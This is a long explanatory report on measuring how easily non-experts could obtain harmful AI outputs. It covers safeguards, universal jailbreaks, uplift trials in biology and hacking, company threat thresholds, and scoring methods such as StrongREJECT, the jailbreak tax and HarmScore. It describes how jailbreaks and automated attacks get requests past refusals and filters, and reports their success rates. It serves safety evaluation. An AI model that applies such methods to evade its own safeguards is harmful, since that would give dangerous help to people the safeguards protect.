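# How to measure the accessibility of harmful AI outputs to non-expert users

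## What it means for a harmful output to be accessible

General-purpose AI models produce text, computer code or images on request. Hundreds of millions of people use one every week, mostly through chatbots. Some outputs, such as malicious software, a fake sexual image of a real person, or advice on growing a dangerous virus, could help someone cause serious harm. A developer about to release a model, or a regulator who oversees it, has to ask who could obtain such an output and use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, records that in 2025 multiple companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

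The accessibility of a harmful output is how likely a given kind of person is to obtain it and be able to use it, with a stated amount of time, money and skill. A non-expert, or novice, is someone without specialist training in the harmful task or in attacking AI systems.

Researchers define novices differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as anyone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial that admitted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, half of whom came from biological fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) relied on participants' own reports of their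 backgrounds, and its pool ranged from students to expert red-teamers, who are practised at making AI systems misbehave. A red-teamer with no biology experience may get answers from a model that an ordinary member of the public would not.

### How developers guard a chatbot

Clymer and colleagues describe the safeguards they expect a leading AI company to use. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines certain requests. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that check the user's request and the model's answer and block either. The company also logs suspicious requests, suspends or bans the accounts behind them, and in serious cases reports the user to the police. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Bengio and colleagues call such layering defence in depth, and include barriers outside the AI system, such as controls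 on materials needed for a biological attack.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks work for only some requests. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a field, and Clymer and colleagues add the condition that applying it is automatic or trivial for a human. That condition matters for accessibility because a person with no skill can then reuse a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find.

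Most of these layers do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see how people use the copies, cannot take them back, and cannot stop a user from retraining the model until it no longer refuses.

### Four links in a chain

For a harmful output to be of use to someone, four things have to happen. The person reaches a capable system. The system gives an answer. The answer is correct, and this person can tell that it is. The person can carry it out. With the short names reach, answer, recognition and execution, the probability of the whole is

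P(harmful use) = P(reach) × P(answer | reach) × P(recognition | answer) × P(execution | recognition)

where the bar means "given". Each term counts only the people who got through the step before it.

The product can never be larger than its smallest term. If one in a hundred people with a sound plan could carry it out, then at most one in a hundred would succeed overall, even if the model never refused a request. The terms also have to describe the same people and the same effort. Someone persistent enough to get past a filter is probably better than average at spotting a bad answer, so multiplying a figure for one group by a figure for another can give a badly wrong estimate. Each probability covers a whole attempt, including retries, rather than a single request. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

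Different kinds of evidence bear on different links.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The person gets to use a capable model | Prices, identity checks and account rules; which open-weight models exist; threat models, which state who might try and with what resources |
| Answer | The model gives the harmful content | Automated scoring of replies; tests by lay people and undercover investigators; expert red-teaming |
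| Recognition | The content is correct and the person can tell | Expert grading of answers; experiments in which novices work on knowledge and planning tasks |
| Execution | The person carries it out | Experiments in laboratories and on practice computer networks |

Records of real misuse span the categories in the table. A criminal case may show that somebody got through all four links, but it seldom shows how many others tried and failed. Expert forecasts provide estimates for links that nobody can test directly.

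The accessibility of a harmful output depends on all the models on the market, since a user refused by one may find another that helps. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares safeguards across companies and sets out a minimal standard from the research group FAR.AI, reports that safeguards differ greatly by company and by field. Some are hardened, while testers broke others quickly and cheaply. A test of a single well-guarded product therefore overstates the difficulty for anyone willing to try others.

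Claims about the answer link need careful reading. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several leading 2025 models and report that 89.6% of the novices gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. The figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, so a participant who never triggered a safeguard would count the same as one who defeated it. It therefore doesn't measure the share of blocked requests that participants got past, but it does suggest that safeguards were a minor nuisance on these tasks.

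The recognition link is easy to overlook because a fluent wrong answer looks the same as a fluent right one to a non-expert. In the same experiment, participants with AI who said they were completely certain were right about 45% of the time. Most of them (83.1%) had tried to verify what the models told them. AI models working alone also often scored higher than novices with access to AI, so good help was available but people failed to elicit it or trust it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but misleading reply may deter a determined user better than a refusal, which the user can spot at once. This safeguard would make bad answers harder to recognize without changing the answer link.

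Execution requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly write down. Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work for eight weeks on laboratory tasks modelled on the production of a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but did not request the right ones more often. They failed at execution because they did not recognise incorrect output, and researchers who recorded only final success could not have distinguished the two problems.

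### With AI against without, novice against expert

People often confuse two comparisons. One is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what the same kind of people achieve without it. The other is the gap between novices and experts, which helps show whether the public still needs specialist training to carry out a dangerous task.

Zhang and colleagues measured both uplift and the gap between novices and experts. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 0.051 with only the internet and 0.277 with AI, while experts with only the internet scored 0.222. This large uplift took the novices past the experts. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.253, still below the experts' 0.325. Uplift can be large even when novices still score below experts, and it can be small when novices were nearly as good as experts to begin with.

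A headline such as "novices beat experts" omits that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. Experts who also used AI might pull ahead of the novices because, as Hong and colleagues argue, people who know a field can ask sharper questions and reject bad suggestions. A regulator needs the experts' scores as a yardstick for what novices can now do, but finding out whether AI helps experts more than novices would take a fourth group, experts with AI, which this comparison lacked.

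Any uplift figure depends on the baseline, meaning what a study counts as "without AI". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies and found that some give the comparison group basic internet search, while others give it human experts or different software. The baseline also changes over time as AI features spread into ordinary tools and open-weight models improve, so a new model can look harmless compared with last year's models even when the total help available has grown a good deal.

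### Marginal risk

Marginal risk applies the same idea to society as a whole. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines it, for open-weight models, as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. An answer that repeats biological facts that are on Wikipedia has almost no marginal risk, even if it looks alarming.

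The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence for added risk, assesses how easily new defences could be built, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but they did not conclude that those analyses were wrong.

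For fake intimate images, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable, because open image models had reduced the skill needed to make them. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 before the recent image models arrived. But users can adapt an open model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, non-experts can use it much more easily than Photoshop. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone.

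A fact can be public and still be hard for a novice to find, combine with other facts, or apply to a particular problem. The argument that information is already on Wikipedia is therefore sound, but it covers less than people sometimes claim. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the comparison group could use the open internet and answered only about 5% of questions correctly, while the group with AI answered over 17% correctly. The models provided help that publication alone had not. The fair test of whether information is "already available" is how well the same people do with a search engine in the same time.

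### Ratios and percentage points

Suppose one AI system raises the share of people who succeed at a harmful task from 5% to 20%, and another raises it from 0.01% to 0.04%. Both increases are fourfold, but among 10,000 people who try, the first system adds 1,500 successes and the second adds three. The number of added successes equals the number of people who try multiplied by the difference between the two rates, p₁ − p₀, and the ratio p₁/p₀ does not determine it. Three may still be far too many if each could kill thousands, so a judgement needs both rates, the number of people likely to try, and the severity of the harm.

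Ratios make a difference look small when the starting rate is high. In the trial of Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, against 68.8% of the group with AI. The ratio is only 1.25, and it could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The difference is 13.5 percentage points, though it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

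The ratio is also unstable when successes are rare. Four of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of 76 in the comparison group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The resulting ratio of 0.79 would suggest that AI made completion less likely, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.18.

Some published multiples are not ratios of success rates. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but a rise from about 5% to just over 17% is roughly three and a half times. Their interval for the figure is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Odds ratios and plain ratios are nearly equal for rare events but differ more for common ones. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the success rate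 by 1.6 and the odds by four.

### Safeguards on, safeguards off

With safeguards off, a test measures the underlying model rather than the product that people can use. Zhang and colleagues tested with safeguards in place, while Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues therefore provides evidence about recognition and execution, but it does not show whether a member of the public would have got the same help from the commercial chatbot.

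Safeguards can be removed to different degrees. Switching off the classifiers leaves refusal training in place, whereas Clymer and colleagues' unguarded version is a model trained to answer every request. An unguarded test also does not necessarily show the worst case. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, since more practised users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

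If novices fail in a test with safeguards on, the model may lack the ability to help, or it may be refusing. These cases call for different responses, because a model that lacks the ability poses little danger even after a jailbreak, whereas the safety of a model that refuses depends on its filters. Scoring can hide the difference. On one of their long virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave a refusal by a model working alone a score of zero, the same score a useless answer would get.

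Developers can test a model twice, and Bengio and colleagues note that company safety frameworks commonly require a capability test before safeguards are added and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. In the procedure of Clymer and colleagues, testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The result is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Safeguards increase the time it takes to get a harmful answer, and accessibility depends on whether a novice would spend that time.

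Results with safeguards on also become outdated quickly. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing far more often while the team was still designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. With open-weight models, the test with safeguards off is the better measure of what people can get, because users can remove the refusals.

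## Threat models of non-expert and expert misusers

The probabilities in the four-link chain are undefined until an analyst specifies who is making the attempt. A threat model states who might cause a harm, with what resources, and by which steps. Two testers can put the same questions to the same AI model and disagree about accessibility because one is picturing a teenager and the other a funded laboratory team.

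### How an analyst builds a threat model

To build a threat model, an analyst first identifies the actor and the motive, which determines what counts as success. An extortionist wants money and has reason to avoid mass deaths, while a terrorist group may want to cause them. The analyst then describes the actor's skill in the harmful field, skill with AI systems, money, time and equipment. Finally, the analyst lists the steps from the first idea to the harm and marks the one where most such actors would fail.

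In one threat model, a pupil wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake sexual image. The pupil has a phone, a free evening, almost no money and no training in image editing. The pupil must find a photograph, make the fake and share it. Before image models, most pupils would have failed to make a convincing fake. A threat model for a biological attack also describes the misuser's goal, resources, skills and steps, but it includes months of work, laboratory equipment and several steps at which most people would fail.

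The companies that build the most capable models reserve their formal threat models for much larger harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out the dangers it tests for, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria:

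- a plausible causal path leads from the model to the harm;
- tests can follow the relevant capability closely;
- the harm is severe;
- the same actor could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

The harm from the fake image is not severe enough for OpenAI's framework to cover. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, but frameworks of this kind do not cover the harmful outputs that novices can get most easily.

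Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. For its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain, because there is little historical data, but still useful for prioritising scenarios, which seems reasonable. A threat model makes assumptions explicit enough to test, but it is not evidence that the people it describes exist.

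The choice of actor also affects which safeguards matter. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threat models behind an earlier weapons threshold involve large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than model theft to give them that access. Google DeepMind likewise considers the actors who would gain most from help with such weapons unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. Tests of the risk from weak actors should therefore use the product sold to the public.

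### Skill in the field and skill with AI

"Expert" can refer to skill with AI or skill in the relevant field. A virologist may never have tried to get past a refusal, and a practised jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct. In terms of the four links, skill with AI mainly affects whether a person gets an answer, while skill in the field mainly affects whether they can recognise a good answer and carry it out.

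*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people below the level of expert hackers attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with access to AI tools. The research organisation RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. The results were meant to reflect skill at hacking, but patience with a chatbot probably influenced them too.

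Inexperience with AI affects how much help users get from a model, even when it refuses nothing. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image, though they could have photographed their cell cultures and asked the model about them.

Anyone can reuse a universal jailbreak, while laboratory skill takes each person months to acquire. A threat model that assumes users have no jailbreaking skill can therefore become outdated the day someone publishes a universal jailbreak. A group can also pool its members' skills, so no member needs both jailbreaking and laboratory skill.

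### How three companies describe the actor

Anthropic's policy, in wording that took effect on July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain known types of these weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the policy, calls this threshold CB-1.

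The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. Without the model, that team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an illustration).

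Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of the change, the earlier text referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the revision a clarification. The new text is easier to test because it specifies what the model has to replace. It also shows that who counts as a non-expert depends on the threshold, since a recent PhD is an expert under CB-1 but lacks the expertise that CB-2 is about.

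OpenAI's lower level, High, applies to a model that gives meaningful help to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The upper level, Critical, applies if the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". It also applies if the model, once connected to equipment, can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

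OpenAI does not mention novices in either of its levels for hacking. High covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical covers models that find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or that plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal. If the user only has to supply a goal, their skill hardly matters, and accessibility depends on who can reach the model and whether it complies.

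These definitions date from April 2025 and may change, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Press accounts have also used "novice" more loosely than OpenAI does. Fortune (2025) described novice uplift as help for people with limited scientific knowledge, which would include someone with only school biology.

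Google DeepMind's critical level for these weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, the company added a lower level for the same actors, covering harm that is significant but not severe. It describes the actors in both levels by their resources and does not mention skill. It does not specify any actor in its level for cyberattacks.

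The table applies the three wordings for known or general weapons threats to some invented people. The entries are inferences from the text.

| Invented person | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate with modest savings | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Physics graduate with modest savings | Covered | Doubtful, since the background must be relevant | Covered |
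| Virologist with a doctorate and modest savings | Beyond a basic background | Beyond a basic background | Covered |
| Rich person with no scientific training | Below a basic background | Below a basic background | Probably too well resourced |

A headline that a model "helps novices" can therefore refer to a physics graduate at one company and a poorly funded virologist at another. None of these definitions describes somebody with no technical education, although most people would picture a member of the public.

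All three also leave out skill with AI. Google DeepMind accounts for it in testing instead. Its evaluators give the model extra tools and computing power, and the company acknowledges that other people may put more effort into drawing out a capability than its own assessors do. This caution is sensible, but it means a company can decide that a model would help weak actors without evidence from any such actors. That decision doesn't show how much an untrained user would get from the product.

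The baselines differ as well. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic lets the comparison team use the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stays the same as ordinary tools improve, but it is hard to recreate in an experiment. If the comparison group in a 2026 study uses a search engine that writes AI summaries, finding no difference between the groups does not show that the model would fall below OpenAI's threshold.

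### How many people try, and how often they succeed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, and 100 experts each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of disasters is then one for each group.

If novices and experts are each expected to produce one success, an AI system that triples either group's chance of success raises the expected total from two to four, with three from the group it helps and one from the other. The expected harm is therefore the same whichever group gets the help, as long as the multiples are equal and the successes are equally harmful.

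The answer changes if the system instead adds one percentage point to everyone's chance of success. Then 100,000 novices would produce 1,000 more successes, and 100 experts would produce one more. So the argument that novices matter more because there are more of them depends on how the system helps. A fact that any chatbot can supply, for example, may greatly help people who lacked it without helping those who already knew it.

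Severity can reverse the ranking. Expected harm is

N × p × H

where N is the number of people who try, p the chance that each succeeds, and H the average harm from a success. If an expert's success kills ten times as many people as a novice's, tripling the experts' chance adds ten times as many expected deaths.

N can change too. In their trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. They call this onboarding and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If something similar happened outside a study, more people would make serious attempts, and tripling N does as much damage as tripling p. An experiment that recruits its participants fixes N in advance, so it can show whether people persist once they have started but not how many would have started on their own.

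### Whether to measure novices or experts first

Some people who work on biological risk think the focus on novices is a mistake. They argue experts will benefit from a better model first, because experts know what to ask and can reject a bad answer. By the time an untrained person completes a difficult laboratory procedure with AI, people with partial training may have been using the same model for a long time to solve problems in their own work. A regulator who waits for novices to succeed would then get the warning too late.

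Past cases give this view some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had a biological weapons programme led by people with graduate degrees. A senior researcher at a US army biodefence laboratory probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Two cases can't show how often misusers are experts, but an experiment restricted to novices would have excluded the people behind both.

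The main reason to start with novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill on a massive scale if given the means. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have 0.2 on average. For the two groups to pose equal danger, an expert's chance of success would have to be 1,500 times a novice's. That ratio assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to kill on this scale, which nobody has measured. Wider access also makes potential attackers harder to monitor, since a government can watch a few hundred specialists more easily than every science graduate.

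Jonas Sandbrink, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), linked the two concerns to different kinds of tool. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly lower the barrier to misuse, because they can explain existing knowledge and guide people who lack training. Biological design tools, models trained on biological data to propose new proteins or other molecules, mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they could let skilled people make something worse than any known agent. Sandbrink also warned that the two could converge, with chatbots making the design tools usable by more people.

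The company frameworks reflect both concerns. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology concern the barrier, while OpenAI's Critical level largely concerns the ceiling. CB-2 combines the two because it covers a very high level of harm that teams could achieve without a leading specialist. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact as alternative sources of the same risk.

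Much of the dispute is about whether experts gain first, and there is little evidence on this. On the easiest attack in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if experts gained first. But the differences in speed were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the estimates for completing whole attacks. The trial also included no expert hackers, and people who already do well on an easy task have little room to improve.

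Experts are also harder to study than non-experts. Two people with the same title may differ by twenty years of practice, so randomly assigned groups must be large to be comparable. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results.

Those who want to measure novices and those who want to measure experts have fairly similar people in mind. The latter worry most about people with some training who lack a particular piece of knowledge or technique. OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant background and Anthropic's has a science degree, so both are already close to this middle group. A regulator would learn more from testing that group directly than from another comparison between complete beginners and professors.

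### Finding the step where most people fail

Very rare successes are impractical to measure directly because the experiment would need too many people. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes roughly 770 people in each group, and the invented expert pool had only 100. Detecting a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 would take close to 800,000 people in each group. Researchers therefore have to split the path to harm into steps and measure those.

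Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has an 80% chance of making a sound plan, a 50% chance of then getting the materials, a 1% chance of producing the weapon and a 25% chance of using it as intended. The chance of completing all four steps is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. An AI system that made every plan perfect would raise this to only 1.25 in 1,000. One that raised the chance of production from 1% to 5% would raise it to 5 in 1,000, even though 95% of the people who reached that step would still fail there.

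Improving a step that succeeds with probability p can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p. AI therefore has the most room to make a difference at the step least likely to succeed. For production, whether AI can make that difference depends on how much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which laboratory experiments have tried to determine.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. Their own results illustrate why, since AI helped novices most at the start, but almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without it. AI would have looked more dangerous than it did in the full attacks if they had tested only the opening questions, and they would have missed its help if they had recorded only completion of the hardest attacks.

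Different actors face different bottlenecks. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's threat model has money and trained staff but lacks a rare specialist, while a graduate working alone may lack laboratory practice and equipment. The same chatbot answer could therefore be decisive for the team but useless to the graduate.

The hardest step can also change as AI improves. If AI help raised the chance of production in the invented example from 1% to 50%, the overall chance would be 5%, and using the weapon as intended, at 25%, would become the hardest step. Further progress on production could then at most double the overall chance. A company that still tested only production would miss any new help AI gave with using the weapon.

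## Automated scoring of harmful answers

The cheapest way to test a step is to send a model many harmful requests and score the replies with a program. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) could run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. These tests mainly measure the answer link, although some newer scoring methods are also meant to measure whether an answer would be of any use.

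### From a list of requests to a percentage

Researchers first collect requests that a model ought to refuse. They then choose a way of asking, either the bare request or a version that applies a jailbreak. The model replies, and a grader marks each reply as a success or a failure. The grader may be a person, a search for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model with written instructions. The attack success rate is

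successes ÷ attempts

and a paper usually reports it as a percentage.

The list of requests alone can distort this rate. In one popular list of 520 requests, Souly and colleagues found 24 that asked for bomb-making instructions, so a model's handling of that one topic counted 24 times. Other lists contained questions that nobody could answer, such as whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" when the request gives no symptoms. Some contained questions that models answer without any jailbreak, so a "success" on those is not evidence of a weak safeguard.

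A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for both harmful and harmless requests. Beam, an open-weight model, refused or steered away from 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones. The 88.9% is an average over conversation turns and kinds of harm, so Beam could have complied far more often with requests for one kind of harm. It also applies only to copies that nobody has retrained.

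### Replies that are neither refusals nor help

Many early studies counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. One published attack had a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most replies were vacuous or incoherent, and the full text of a supposed bomb recipe contained nothing anyone could act on.

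Other replies have real content but still don't help a layperson. The content may be wrong, or it may be correct but assume knowledge of the field, for example by naming a technique without explaining it. Only an expert could use the second kind of reply, but it counts the same toward the attack success rate whoever asks.

StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues built in 2024, was an early attempt to score usefulness. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

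(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with 4 for specific and 2 for convincing gets (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5, and any refusal gets 0.

Five hired labellers rated 1,361 replies on the same 0-to-1 scale to check the StrongREJECT grader. A search for refusal phrases overstated the human scores by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, while StrongREJECT's had 0.85. Anyone using the phrase search to find the most dangerous jailbreak would therefore probably have picked a poor one.

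StrongREJECT has two weaknesses as a measure of accessibility. A convincing reply scores well whether or not it is correct. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which made replies easy to check and safe to publish. A high score therefore shows that a safeguard failed, but not that the user gained anything they couldn't have found with a search engine.

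### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak may get a model to answer a request but make the answer worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss. It is difficult to measure with real harmful requests because human graders and grading models may lack the expertise to judge, for example, a bomb design. So they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and scored their answers.

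If B is the share of questions the original model gets right, and J is the share of right answers among the replies a jailbreak obtains, the jailbreak tax is

(B − J) / B

Suppose the original model gets 90% of questions right and the jailbroken model gets 60% right when it answers. The jailbreak tax is then (90 − 60) / 90, or one third. The 60% excludes refusals, so the share of all requests that end in a correct answer is that accuracy multiplied by the jailbreak's success rate. If the jailbreak obtains an answer 80% of the time, the share is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A paper could therefore report an 80% success rate for an attack that produces a correct answer less than half the time.

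Some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy, while the worst reduced it by up to 92% on mathematics. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to answer more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

This tax could reassure developers, since a novice who got past the safeguards would often be left with a worse model. Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about as high on a much larger model from the same family, which suggested it might last. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that among newer models, the tax was smaller for more capable ones. They tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku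 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. One reason is that stronger models understood the most convoluted requests, which weaker models often could not.

The later result is the better guide to capable models, but it probably understates how much performance a novice would lose. Zhu and colleagues phrased each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak and set of questions. No phrasing was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, so a user who stuck with the first one would usually do worse. The loss also varied with the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse lost 40% on average. Planning a harmful project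 may be more like that task than like a multiple-choice test.

Even so, the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, an automated one, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. On three models, it got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on attacks reducing a model's accuracy when they argue that it is safe to release. That seems right, because one skilled person can build such an attack and share it.

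### Actionable and informative answers

Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Easy*, proposed a measure with ordinary users in mind. HarmScore gives a refusal 0. For any other reply it takes two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how actionable the reply is (A) and one for how informative it is (I), and combines them as

√(A × I)

An actionable reply has clear steps and specific actions, and an informative one has relevant, meaningful detail. The formula takes the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a reply with 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other scores 0.3, where a plain average would give 0.5. The lower score is appropriate because a novice can do little with detailed background and no steps, or with clear steps that don't address the problem.

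Chan and colleagues chose these two qualities by experiment. They took ten harmful replies and wrote 16 versions of each, covering every combination of being actionable, informative, coherent and concise or not. Twenty students rated how much harm each version could do if average users without specialist knowledge followed it. In a regression on the ratings, being informative had a weight of 0.45 and being actionable 0.11, while the other two qualities had almost none. HarmScore gives informativeness and actionability equal weight, which the experiment does not support particularly well.

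In a second check, 27 graduate students labelled 360 replies as harmful or not, with three labels for each reply. HarmScore's correlation with their judgements was 0.726, about the same as that of an ordinary success-or-failure grader based on GPT-4o (0.723). An older success-or-failure grader reached 0.638. HarmScore did slightly better than the GPT-4o grader on requests about chemical harm (0.881 against 0.864) and worse on misinformation (0.424 against 0.501), where the user often wants a finished article and has no steps to follow.

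The human judges in both checks gave their impression of a reply, and nobody tried to use one. HarmScore also rewards relevance whether or not the content is correct. Fluent, detailed but wrong instructions could therefore score highly with both the program and the students, although they would fail at the recognition or execution link.

*Speak Easy* simulated its non-technical users. An automated procedure held ordinary-looking exchanges with the model and gathered several candidate replies. Two small language models, which Chan and colleagues had trained to prefer actionable and informative text, then chose among the replies as a user might. With GPT-4o, the average success rate rose from 9.2% for direct requests to 55.5% with this procedure, and the average HarmScore rose from 0.180 to 0.759.

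The scoring is somewhat circular, because the models that chose the replies and the models that scored them were trained to favor the same two qualities, though on separate data. The effect was probably small, since choosing replies at random on one set of requests still gave a HarmScore of 0.723, compared with 0.779 for the trained models. A bigger limitation is that a program simulated the user. It was given the method and carried out every step each time, whereas a person might lose patience or never think of the method. The exchanges take no technical skill to type, but only tests with lay people can show how many would come up with them.

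### Repeated tries

An attack success rate for single tries can make a model look much safer than it is for a persistent user. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 64% after 50 tries (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and 95% after 149. Switching between jailbreaks also helps. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, and the best had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74. Taking the best result for each request raised the average to 0.95.

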